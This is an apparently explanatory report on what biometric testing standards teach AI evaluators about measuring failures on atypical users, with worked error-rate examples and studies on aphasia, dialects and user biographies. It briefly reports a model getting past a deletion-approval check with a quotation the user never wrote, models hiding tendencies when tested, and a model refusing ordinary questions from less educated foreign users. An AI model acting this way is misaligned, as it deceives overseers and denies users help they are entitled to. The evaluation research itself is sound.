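# Measuring AI performance on users far from the training distribution: what biometric testing can teach

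## How biometric systems and AI models are tested

Biometric recognition automatically recognises people from their bodies and behaviour, using traits such as fingerprints, irises, faces and voices. Phones, border gates and benefit offices use it to check that people are who they claim to be. Biometric performance testing measures how often these systems get this wrong. In AI evaluation, testers similarly give a model a set of tasks and count how often the result is acceptable.

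Tests of biometric systems and AI models usually produce a percentage, which can hide failures on atypical users, whose inputs or ways of using a system are rare or absent in the data behind it. A fingerprint reader may fail someone whose job has worn the ridges off their fingers, and a language model may fail someone who writes in a language that hardly appears in its training data. Because there are few atypical users, failures on them barely change the average. Biometric testers have worked on this problem for decades, and this report considers how much of their practice AI evaluators could borrow.

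### From finger to decision

A fingerprint lock on an office door is one example of a biometric system. The main international standard for testing such systems is *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), developed jointly by the global standards bodies ISO and IEC. The stages below follow its general model.

An employee first has to enrol, which means that the system creates and stores a reference to compare with that person's later samples. The sensor captures an image of the finger. Software cleans up the image, locates the print and checks the quality; if the image is too smudged, the employee tries again. The software then extracts features, keeping only the measurements that are both distinctive and repeatable (in a fingerprint, typically the points where ridges end or fork). The system stores these measurements as the reference, often after a trial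 match to check that the reference works.

The next morning the employee touches the sensor again. Capture, quality check and feature extraction run as before, and this time they produce a probe. The system compares the probe with the stored reference and computes a score, higher for greater similarity. If the score exceeds a threshold, which an administrator has set, the door opens. (This is verification, where a person claims one identity and the system checks it. In identification the system searches the whole database for likely candidates.)

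The score is a measure of similarity and nothing more, a point that the US National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010) makes at some length. Two captures of one finger never agree exactly, because pressure, skin, sensor and surroundings all change a little. Two different people, meanwhile, can happen to look alike to the software. A system works well when the variation within each person is small compared with the variation between people. Where the two overlap, it makes errors, and the errors come in two kinds:

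- The false non-match rate is the share of completed comparisons between samples of the same person that the system wrongly rejects.
- The false match rate is the share of completed comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts.

Both definitions cover only completed comparisons. People who cannot produce a usable reference complete none, so testers count them separately, as failures to enrol.

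A made-up example shows how the threshold links the two rates. Ten comparisons of a person with their own reference give scores of 91, 88, 86, 83, 79, 77, 74, 68, 61 and 42. Ten comparisons between different people give 66, 58, 52, 47, 41, 38, 33, 29, 24 and 18.

| Threshold | Same-person scores wrongly rejected | False non-match rate | Different-person scores wrongly accepted | False match rate |
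|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | 0% | 41, 47, 52, 58, 66 | 50% |
| 55 | 42 | 10% | 58, 66 | 20% |
| 70 | 42, 61, 68 | 30% | none | 0% |

No threshold brings both the false match rate and the false non-match rate to zero, because one same-person score (42) is lower than four of the different-person scores. A tester could report a false non-match rate of 0% by choosing a threshold that accepts half the strangers. ISO/IEC therefore require testers to report both rates at the same threshold.

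Suppose the ten same-person scores came from ten employees, and the score of 42 came from one with worn fingertips. Raising the threshold from 40 to 55 makes the office safer for everybody, but the system then wrongly rejects that one employee.

It also matters whether the 42 was bad luck or is typical of that finger. Suppose the lock allows three attempts. If every employee has an independent 10% chance of rejection on each attempt, the chance of failing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If instead one employee in ten fails every time and the others never do, 10% of the staff are still locked out after three attempts. The false non-match rate on single attempts is 10% in both cases. ISO/IEC warn that multi-attempt estimates based on single comparisons ignore the correlation between a person's attempts and can be quite inaccurate, so testers have to measure multi-attempt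 rates directly.

### Capability and alignment evaluations

AI testers work with a similar chain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a body of nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that testers present to a model. Each task, such as a multiple-choice question, is a test item. The testers fix a protocol that covers prompt wording, model settings and scoring rules. The model produces an output for each item, and a grader scores it. The grader may be a simple rule (such as whether the answer matches the key), a person, or an LLM judge, which is a second language model given written scoring criteria.

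Then somebody takes an average. With *n* items and a score *s* of 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other, the headline figure is

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

so that 490 acceptable outputs on 500 items make 98%.

Retries cause the same problem in AI testing as they do at the office door. Some evaluators run each item several times and report "pass@k", which counts an item as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model gets an item right half the time and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 on that item is about 97%. That figure may fairly describe what the model can do at its best, but a user who asks only once has a 50% chance of getting a correct answer.

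A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as fix a bug or answer a chemistry question. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended and avoids harm, deception and manipulation. *Propensities Please* (2026), a paper on models that hide their tendencies from testers, describes the difference in terms of propensity. A model may be able to do something harmful, and the alignment evaluator wants to know how readily it will. A developer's release report often includes both kinds of evaluation. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has chapters on software engineering and mathematics, and another on honesty, cooperation with misuse and cheating during training.

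Alignment evaluations tend to have less tightly defined tasks and to depend more on the grader. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises Anthropic's broadest alignment test, which starts from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and runs 2,300 sessions for each model. An investigator model plays the user, invents the results of tools and can rewind the conversation to try another line. A separate judge model then scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. This design tests many situations at low cost, but the users are imitated by a model, and it is doubtful that these imitations stumble, misspell or lose patience in the ways that unusual people do.

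Alignment testers also face a problem that has no real counterpart in testing fingerprint locks. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and *Propensities Please* warns that if a model hides its tendencies when observed, its behaviour in tests is a bad guide to its behaviour in use.

The difference that matters more for atypical users is that biometric testers count people, while AI testers count questions. A biometric tester recruits people, called the test crew, to stand in for a target population, which is everyone the system is meant to serve, including those who cannot use it. Each comparison can therefore be traced to a person. An AI benchmark is a list of questions that usually don't come from particular people. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on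 the wider universe of similar questions. This distinction is useful, and evaluators often blur it, but both measures are about questions. To measure accuracy over a population of users, a tester would have to collect different data.

### The training distribution

A model learns from examples. The training distribution is the mix of those examples: which kinds of input occur, and how often.

Frequency matters because training lowers the model's average error over the mix. Write *w* for the share of a given kind of input and *e* for the model's error rate on that kind. The average error is then

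E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Suppose one dialect makes up 0.1% of the examples. Even if the model fails on every sentence in it, the dialect adds only 0.001 to *E*. Cutting the error rate by 0.2 percentage points on a kind of input that makes up half of the examples would lower *E* by the same amount. (Training uses a smoother quantity than a plain error rate, but weights the examples the same way.) Rare kinds of input therefore get little of the model's improvement unless developers give them more weight. If a test has the same mix as the training data, the tester will hardly notice the failure.

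A user is far from the training distribution when most of their inputs are of kinds that make up little or none of the training data. Distance is a matter of degree, and the same person can be near for some requests and far for others. Distance is a reason to measure performance, but it doesn't guarantee failure, because models often handle rare inputs by drawing on what they learned from similar, more common ones. For example, a model may do quite well in a language with little training data if a closely related language has a lot.

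It is hard for outside testers to measure how far a user is from a model's training distribution. Anthropic describes the training data for its September 2026 models as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and says that output quality varies by language. Without the proportions of that mix, testers have to guess at the distance from proxies such as the amount of web text in a user's language.

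Biometric systems also have atypical users. The National Research Council points out that almost any biometric trait will be missing in some people, because they lack the body part, because work or surroundings have worn the trait away, or because their form of it is unusual in a way that confuses the system. The last case is the closest to that of users far from an AI model's training data, because the sensor gets a good signal but the software can't use it properly.

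### Rare users and rare outputs

A tail failure is a failure concentrated in a small share of users or cases, so it barely changes the average. People in AI use "tail" for two situations that need different tests.

One is the tail of rare users. Few people write in the dialect from the example above, but a model may fail on, say, six in ten of each person's requests.

The other is the tail of rare outputs, where the model very seldom does something bad, but it could happen to any user. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Claude Fable 5.1 satisfied it with a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found workarounds of this type in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and nothing in its account suggests that the user was unusual.

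To find a rare output, a tester may have to send the same sort of request thousands of times. Anthropic concede that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test sessions to characterise well, and they call this an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluation. OpenAI similarly caution in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Failures that are common among a rare group of users take far fewer attempts to find. If a failure occurs six times in ten for such a group, it will almost certainly show up within five attempts, but only if the test includes someone from that group or a faithful copy of their requests. Adding a million requests from typical users won't reveal it.

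A pooled rate alone doesn't show how risk is distributed among users. A harmful output seen once in 10,000 sessions may be a small risk that everyone shares, or a near certainty for one user in 10,000. The tester has to check whose sessions produced the harmful outputs to tell these cases apart.

NIST shows how to separate questions that a model consistently gets wrong from those it gets wrong only occasionally. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, word problems about small tables of data and questions about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less when a question was repeated and more from one question to another. On the logic problems, a model was more likely to get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Evaluators could apply the same statistics to people instead of questions, to separate users whom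 a model fails consistently from users with occasional bad luck. They would need several results for each person, labelled by person, and ordinary benchmark data have no such label.

### Whom the other 2% falls on

If a model has 1,000 users who each send 100 requests, and it succeeds 98% of the time, 2,000 of the 100,000 requests fail. Every user could have two failed requests, which is a nuisance. Or all 100 requests could fail for 20 users while the other 980 notice nothing, or half could fail for 40 users. The overall success rate is 98% in all three cases, so a report must include more than that rate to show which users the failures affect.

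Biometric testing is instructive partly because of its age. NIST's tests of recognition error go back to 1970, and testers have run live volunteers through biometric systems under written protocols since the 1990s. In 1994 the leaders of the US Biometric Consortium asked the field how repeatable its performance tests were. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield judged in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing* (2010) that such questions were still not fully resolved, so the field should not be treated as a finished model. It does, however, have a common standard, first issued in 2006, which separately defines tests on stored data, in staged use and in real service. For AI, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide released for comment in January 2026, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

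The comparison is imperfect because AI answers often can't be checked against a known fact. A biometric tester who supervised the collection knows whether two fingerprints came from one person, but someone often has to judge whether a chatbot's advice was acceptable, and that grader may itself do worse on unusual users.

Biometric testers worked with volunteers in person, which most AI evaluators still don't do. Wayman and colleagues argue that a biometric test measures everything that goes into it, including the volunteers' attitudes and behaviour. Eventually a volunteer arrives whose finger the sensor cannot read, and the tester has to record the case.

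## Which users are far from the training data

To decide whether someone is an atypical user, a tester has to choose how finely to sort inputs into kinds and how rare a kind must be in the training data. For a speech transcriber, the tester might call a kind of recording rare if it makes up less than 0.1% of the training data. A person would then be atypical if more than half of their own recordings were of rare kinds. For example, someone who dictates 100 messages would be atypical if 70 of them had pauses of a length found in less than 0.1% of the training recordings.

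Both cut-offs are conventions. A tester who groups long pauses with short ones will find fewer atypical users, so the test report should include the cut-offs and the list of kinds.

A person can meet this definition whether or not the system fails them. If testers called people atypical only when the system failed them, the claim that systems do worse on atypical users would be true by definition and could not be tested. The definition also applies to one system at a time, so the person with long pauses may be an ordinary user of a keyboard.

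### Minority, disabled and vulnerable people

An atypical user is rare in the training data but may not belong to a demographic minority, which is a small share of a population. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models did well on everyday questions about the United States and much worse on questions asked in Amharic about Ethiopian culture. Yet Amharic speakers are not a linguistic minority in Addis Ababa. Members of a small church who write standard English are a minority, but they are typical users of an English chatbot.

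Disability is more closely related to distance from the training data, at least as Mankoff, Kasnitz and colleagues define it in *Areas of Strategic Visibility* (2021), a position statement on biometrics. They define disability by the failure of infrastructure to meet people's needs, so it too depends on the system. A wheelchair user is typical when typing to a chatbot but not when using a face camera mounted for standing adults. However, disability also includes barriers that have nothing to do with data. Mankoff and colleagues mention doors that close before a slow walker can reach them, which happens even if the recognition software works perfectly.

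A vulnerable person is someone whom a failure would hurt badly, or who would struggle to notice it. This is different from being atypical, which may affect how likely a failure is. For example, a person in crisis may write ordinary sentences, and a failure may only annoy a wealthy person with a rare accent.

### Hard cases

If an ordinary user has a bandaged finger for a week, their *q* for a fingerprint lock is 1 during that week but tiny over the whole year. The definition therefore needs to specify a period, and a single session makes sense for most tests. The same applies to a typical user who is drunk, feverish or typing with one hand.

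Suppose 2% of users are always atypical, and each of the others has a 1% chance of being atypical on any given day. About 3% of users are then atypical each day, but over a year about 97% of the users who are normally typical will be atypical at least once. Testers should include temporary cases but count them separately, because a person with a bandage can come back next week, which would not help someone with no fingerprints.

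Apert syndrome is a rare genetic condition that fuses fingers and alters the shape of the skull and face. It can make someone atypical for fingerprint and face recognition systems for life, but it doesn't affect how they write to a chatbot. The diagnosis alone doesn't determine whether fingerprint scanning will work, because surgeons often separate the fingers and a scanner may then read some of them.

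Aphasia is a language disorder that follows brain injury, often a stroke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimated incidence of 0.06%. Some people with aphasia struggle to get words out, while others speak fluently but with wrong words or sounds. The usual measure of a transcriber is its word error rate, the number of words it substitutes, inserts or leaves out divided by the number spoken. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), the rate for OpenAI's transcriber Whisper averaged 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for a control group. Individual rates ranged from 5.1% to 102% with aphasia and from 7.2% to 86.0% without. (Inserted words can push the rate above 100%.) The lowest error rate was for a speaker with aphasia, so a diagnosis is only a rough guide to who is atypical.

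A fluent speaker of a rare dialect has no impairment, and their neighbours understand them easily, but the training data contains too little of the dialect. The definition is weak here because many dialect speakers switch to the standard language when they talk to a machine, so their recorded inputs look typical. A tester who counts only those inputs will miss the effort these speakers make to adapt.

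### What the biometric standard covers

The introduction to ISO/IEC's biometric testing standard, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), divides the relevant variables as follows.

| Treatment | Variables |
|---|---|
| Discussed explicitly | Sex, age, weight, height, skin lightness, ethnicity, gender, language |
| Named as relevant, not discussed: temporary states | Makeup, eyewear, masks, clothing, hairstyle, intoxication, closed eyes, pose |
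| Named as relevant, not discussed: disease and injury | Eye surgery, cataracts, vision correction, stroke, cleft lip, Apert syndrome, missing digits |
| Named as relevant, not discussed: disability | No examples |

Most of the hard cases above fall under variables that ISO/IEC name but do not discuss. Dialect speakers are the exception because they fall under language, but a tester who records only "English" will miss them too.

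The difference matters in practice because ISO/IEC give testers instructions only for the variables the text discusses. For sex, testers must use DNA analysis or the person's own report, and document which they used. For disability, testers have to invent the categories and decide how to establish who belongs in each. ISO/IEC allow this, since their definition of a demographic group is broad enough to include "people with a missing finger". But a tester short of time will probably use only the variables that have instructions.

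The omission can reasonably be defended. Mankoff and colleagues point out that impairments occur together, vary from person to person and change over time, and that adding more categories is not enough to remove the bias. A list of disabilities might therefore have done little good. ISO/IEC also name disability as relevant, so nobody can cite the standard as grounds for ignoring it.

It would still be a mistake for an AI evaluator to copy the eight discussed variables. Suppose 0.06% of users have aphasia, all of them are over 60, and people over 60 are a quarter of all users. If a transcriber failed every person with aphasia and nobody else, the failure rate for the over-60s would be only 0.24%. The evaluator could report a small gap for age, and for everything else on the list, while the system was useless to everyone with aphasia. Height, weight and skin lightness also have no direct effect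 on typed text. It would be better to copy the reason ISO/IEC give for naming the other variables, which is that they can systematically change the trait or the way people interact with the system. For a chatbot, that suggests traits such as spelling, fluency, dialect and tone.

### When the user says who they are

Much of the evidence on language models comes from experiments that keep the question fixed and change something about the person asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies in front of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 school science questions, all multiple-choice. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. In one comparison the researchers changed only education and country, and kept hobbies and other details the same. The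 science scores, in per cent correct, were:

| Biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated, US | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Highly educated, Iran | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Less educated, US | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Less educated, Iran | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude lost 26 points for the less educated Iranian, much more than the separate effects of education and country would suggest. GPT-4's score hardly changed. Llama did worse with any biography, even the highly educated American's, so education and origin cannot explain most of its loss.

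Claude lost some points by refusing to answer. Across both question sets, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions without a biography. For example, it declined to tell a man from a Russian village when ovulation occurs, saying the question had nothing to do with fishing or old cars.

These users were mostly invented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that the users' biographies may be caricatures and that people seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. But chatbots with a memory feature store details about users and draw on them in later conversations, so the set-up is less artificial than it looks.

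Later models did better in a similar test. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on five sets of factual questions, each question preceded by a one-sentence self-description and accompanied by an instruction to answer objectively. When the description was unrelated to the question, such as an aspiring shipbroker asking about a scientist, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on trivia fell from 87.6% to 60.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by half a point and DeepSeek-R1's did not fall. On biomedical research questions, the drop was smaller in later models but did not disappear: Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 53.2% to 44.1%, Llama 4 from 49.4% to 45.1% and DeepSeek-R1 from 45.1% to 41.8%.

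Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which the description of the user changed whether the answer was correct. In the most common failure, which accounted for 868 cases, the model responded that it did not know something it could answer for an anonymous user. This suggests that such gaps may be easy to fix. The instruction to be objective cut the relative change in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on short factual questions from 22.1% to 0.3%, but for Claude 3 Sonnet only from 89.2% to 57.9%.

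Less educated users do not always get less accurate answers. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested predictions of drug side effects and found that a small medical model was substantially less accurate for users with a postgraduate education or private insurance than for users with little education or unstable housing. A tester who checks only the groups expected to get worse results could miss a gap like this. The newest models in these three studies, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025, so the studies don't show how large such gaps are in models from late 2026.

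### When the user only writes differently

Most users never describe themselves, but their writing styles still differ. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered medical messages without changing their clinical content. Typos, extra white space, missing gender markers and uncertain, dramatic or informal language could all reduce the accuracy of a model's treatment advice, according to Zewe's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*.

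*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that such things changed models' recommendations more than clinicians'. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, with ten physicians, five models and more than 6,000 versions of clinical cases. For each version, the physician or model decided whether the patient should stay at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians on the original message served as the correct answer.

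GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original messages, and the physicians scored 90.5%. When the researchers had the messages rewritten in a more colourful, emotional tone, GPT-4o's score fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9.

Rewriting a message to change its tone might also change its medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. MedGemma-27B would have ranked last by average accuracy on the original messages, but its accuracy changed the least of the five models, falling by only 1.3 points.

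Anxious or excitable patients are not rare, and a model did the rewriting, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of style than about any group of real patients. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested a wider set of 34 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. They took real users' Chinese-language requests for writing help and had a model translate each into English at different levels of fluency. They scored each prompt from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), rather than sorting writers into native and non-native.

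The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but prompts with weak organisation or vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. Each extra point on a scale rating the prompt's writing was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, rated out of five, while using a model ten times larger added only about 0.21 points. An unskilled writer who scores two points lower on several scales could therefore lose more answer quality than the larger model would add.

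These figures are less certain for two reasons. Prompts with low content scores develop their ideas less, so part of the loss may come from missing information rather than disfluency. The scores also came from an LLM judge whose ratings correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of human readers.

### When the user speaks differently

In their study of aphasia, Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper for hallucinations, meaning phrases in the transcript that nobody had spoken. In April and May 2023, they ran it on 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews from 437 speakers with and without aphasia. They transcribed each segment twice and checked by hand where the two versions differed, reasoning that invented text tends to change from run to run.

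Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. For example, it added "Thank you for watching!" to a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince. Of the hallucinations, 38% involved violence, false associations (such as made-up names or illnesses) or false authority. Long pauses seemed to be part of the cause, as silence or near-silence made up 41% of the recording time for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the control group.

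In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers retested the 187 segments that had produced hallucinations. Only 12 still did, 9 from speakers with aphasia and 3 from controls. Hallucinations became much rarer for both groups and the difference between their rates shrank, but on these segments the ratio of the rates grew from about 1.4 to more than 4. Twelve cases are too few to make that ratio reliable, but they show that a gap can seem to narrow or widen depending on whether a report gives the difference or the ratio. A later section discusses this choice.

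Other developers closed more of the gap. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, produced no harmful hallucinations on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, though it got stuck repeating words on ten of them. Relevant training data also help. Transcribed speech from people with aphasia is scarce, and one large collection has only about 100 hours. In *Scaling ASR Improves Zero and Few Shot Learning* (2021), a model was trained on a large and varied body of speech, then on that collection. Its word error rate was 60% below that of an earlier system.

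The gap between speakers with and without aphasia is wider for ordinary transcription errors than for hallucinations. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial services on speech from 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. All six had higher word error rates for speakers with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The best service's error rate was 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for those without, and the worst service's was 17% and 9%.

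People with aphasia are too varied to treat as one group. Across the services, word error averaged 7% for controls, 13% for fluent speakers with aphasia and 21% for non-fluent ones. For global aphasia, the most severe type, the average was about 31%. Whisper ranked third of the six services for the mildest type and last for the most severe, so a buyer who relied on average error could choose a poor service for the people with the greatest difficulty. The transcripts date from October 2023, before the Whisper update, and at least one of the other services has since replaced its model.

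### Finding out who is atypical

In all these studies, the researchers knew or decided who the users were. A developer with a million anonymous users lacks this information, and nobody can compute the performance gap between groups without labels showing which group each user belongs to.

Mankoff and colleagues warn that people who disclose a disability can lose insurance, medical care or a job. They also note that US law forbids employers to ask about disability when hiring. This rule protects applicants from discrimination, but it also keeps auditors of automated job interviews from getting the disability labels they need to detect it.

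The risk is greater when groups are small. If 0.06% of people have aphasia, a service with 100,000 users has about 60 users with the condition. Dividing them by five types of aphasia, four age bands and sex leaves an average of one or two people in each cell. Anyone who knows a user's age, sex and diagnosis could then find that person's results in the published table.

Some evaluators avoid the problem by having a model play the users, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), four models tried to predict how individual people had answered surveys. On a US survey, the best model only matched a simple lookup of typical answers by demographic group. On a survey of values across cultures, all four were 14 to 22 points worse than the lookup. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) write in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation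 of Synthetic Research* that simulated respondents cluster around the average and give too few extreme answers. They add that building a persona from material about a named living person can raise data protection issues. Answering a survey is a different task from writing to a chatbot, but a method that produces too few extreme answers is a poor substitute for atypical users.

People can volunteer for an opt-in panel, consenting to a stated purpose. A panel can also help correct the test. Mei and colleagues asked members of an aphasia support group which style of transcript they wanted, and all six who answered chose the one without fillers, fragments and repetitions. Whisper lost to Amazon's service when the researchers cleaned the text this way, but beat it when they cleaned the text very little.

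The weakness of panels is that they include only people who volunteer. Of the seven people surveyed, five said that speech recognition worked moderately well for them and one said very well, which is surprisingly positive given the error rates. People for whom it hardly works may have given up on it, or may find a survey too hard to complete. Panels also cover only the conditions that recruiters thought to include.

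**Measured traits.** A tester can measure a property of the input instead of relying on a diagnosis, as Koenecke and colleagues did with silence and Zhou and colleagues did with fluency. This includes people without a diagnosis, such as a nervous speaker who pauses a lot, and it suggests what a developer should fix. But a single trait rarely explains all of the extra error. Mei and colleagues found that each additional ten percentage points of silence was associated with about 2.3 points more word error. Speakers with aphasia still had 6.6 points more word error when silence, background noise and demographics were held constant.

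ISO/IEC advise against inferring a person's group from the sample under test, because one flaw can distort both the group assignment and the test result. Their example is a camera lens that changes the apparent width of a face, which affects both. The same problem arises when software measures silence in a recording. If the microphone picks up a quiet voice poorly, that can cause the software to count speech as silence and the transcriber to fail. A second recording, or a person listening, would help distinguish silence from missed speech.

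Recording traits doesn't remove the privacy problem either, because a log of speech features is close to a health record. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech*, a classifier used such features to distinguish people with aphasia from controls with 86.6% accuracy.

**Distance inside the model.** A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and tends to give similar inputs similar numbers. Write *h*(*x*) for the representation of an input *x*. A tester can measure how far *x* lies from the closest training example *t*:

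distance(*x*) = the smallest value of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*t*)‖ over all training examples *t*

Averaging this over a user's inputs gives a score for how atypical the user is, without requiring a diagnosis or a list of user types. The score could identify people nobody had thought to look for. Outside testers would need a stand-in for the training data, such as a sample of ordinary requests.

The more serious problem is that the model learned its representation from the same lopsided data. If it never learned to distinguish unusual inputs from each other or from common ones, the distance will be small exactly where the misunderstanding is worst. For example, the model may represent a long pause after a sentence about Cinderella much as it represents the end of an online video. The speaker would then score as typical, even though the model would still transcribe the pause as "Thank you for watching!"

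## Failure to enrol: the people missing from a biometric error rate

A speech-to-text system produces some output for nearly every speaker, so researchers can count its errors on people with aphasia. A biometric system may fail to enrol someone, and its matching error rates then exclude that person. Testers have separate measures for failed enrolments and for later attempts that fail before any comparison is made.

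### Who counts as a failure

ISO/IEC define the failure-to-enrol rate as the proportion of enrolment transactions in which the system fails to create and store a reference under the enrolment policy. A transaction can contain several attempts. Testers must include:

- people who cannot present the characteristic, such as someone with no fingers;
- people who present it but cannot produce a sample of sufficient quality;
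- people whose new reference does not reliably match them when they try it out.

A tester who only looked in the database would mistakenly count people as enrolled even when their new reference doesn't work, because the system has already stored something for them.

The failure-to-enrol rate depends heavily on the enrolment policy. Someone with dry skin who gives a usable print on the third attempt is enrolled if the policy allows three attempts, but counts as a failure if it allows two. ISO/IEC therefore require testers to describe the policy next to the rate, including the quality threshold and the number of attempts or time allowed.

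The failure-to-enrol rate also depends on its denominator. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which sets out the rules an industry body for sign-in standards uses to certify products, warns that counting transactions can give a higher rate than counting people. Suppose 95 people enrol in one transaction each and five people fail three transactions each. Then 15 of 110 transactions fail, or 13.6%, but only 5% of the people. The rules also exclude anyone who was ineligible to enrol. This is reasonable for a child applying for an adult's card, but an operator who declared people without fingerprints ineligible would remove them from the rate. That is a good reason for ISO/IEC to say explicitly that they are included in it.

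The failure-to-acquire rate is the share of attempts after enrolment that yield no sample fit for comparison, because the person has a temporary injury, the sensor captures nothing, the software cannot extract the features, or the features fall below the quality threshold. A failure to acquire affects one attempt, but a failure to enrol may lock someone out for as long as the system is in use.

### From matching errors to people turned away

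The false non-match rate covers only completed comparisons, so it leaves out both failures to acquire and people who failed to enrol. The rate is useful to a developer who wants to know how well the matching software handles usable samples, but it misleads a buyer who reads it as the share of users who have a problem.

Suppose 1,000 employees try to enrol on a fingerprint lock, and everyone who succeeds makes one attempt to open the door the next morning.

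| Stage | Employees who reach it | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 1,000 | 50 | Failure-to-enrol rate (FTER) 5.0% |
| Acquisition | 950 | 50 | Failure-to-acquire rate (FTAR) 5.3% |
| Comparison | 900 | 18 | False non-match rate (FNMR) 2.0% |

The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a false non-match rate of 2%, yet 118 of the 1,000 employees are still outside.

The formulas in the standard come from following people through the table. An enrolled employee can fail to get in for two reasons. With probability FTAR, the lock gets no usable sample. With probability 1 − FTAR it does get one, and then the comparison fails with probability FNMR. The two cannot both happen on the same attempt, so the false reject rate (FRR) is their sum:

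FRR = FTAR + FNMR(1 − FTAR)

Here that is 0.053 + 0.02 × 0.947, or about 7.2%, which is 68 of the 950 enrolled employees.

The false reject rate still leaves out the 50 people who never enrolled. The generalised false reject rate (GFRR) brings them back, usually by treating each of them as enrolled but rejected on every attempt. A share FTER of people is then certain to fail, and the remaining 1 − FTER fail at the ordinary false reject rate:

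GFRR = FTER + (1 − FTER)FRR

Substituting the formula for FRR gives the version in the standard:

GFRR = FTER + (1 − FTER)FTAR + (1 − FTER)(1 − FTAR)FNMR

The three terms are the table's three groups of failures as shares of all 1,000 employees. They are 5%, 5% and 1.8%, a total of 11.8%. It is often quicker to calculate the success rate and subtract it from 1. An employee has to pass all three stages to open the door, so the success rate is (1 − FTER)(1 − FTAR)(1 − FNMR), or 88.2%.

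These formulas are for systems that allow one attempt; where people can retry, testers have to measure the false reject rate directly. ISO/IEC let testers generalise the rate in other ways, as long as they report which method they used. They say that a generalised rate can be needed to compare systems with different failure-to-enrol rates, but this doesn't require every report to include one.

Excluding people can also make a system look more secure. If a tester compares everyone's probe with everyone's reference, the generalised false accept rate (GFAR) is

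GFAR = FMR(1 − FTAR)(1 − FTER)²

where FMR is the false match rate. The last factor is squared because a stranger gets in only if both the stranger and the person they are mistaken for have enrolled. With a failure-to-enrol rate of 40%, that factor is 0.36, so the generalised false accept rate falls by nearly two-thirds although the matching software is no better. A lock that enrolled nobody would have a perfect score.

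### What a stricter quality check does

A quality check rejects samples that are likely to match badly. ISO/IEC note that a stricter check at enrolment raises the failure-to-enrol rate and improves matching performance. NIST's slide set *FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* includes a small example that lets the reader calculate both effects. Eight face images have quality scores of 97, 94, 74, 68, 57, 32, 29 and 27, and only those scoring 74, 32 and 27 fail to match their references.

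Suppose that the images come from eight different people, and that nobody gets a second try.

| Minimum quality | Images refused | Failed comparisons | False non-match rate | People turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 of 8 | 38% | 3 of 8 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 4 of 8 |
| 50 | 3 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4 of 8 |
| 80 | 6 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 6 of 8 |

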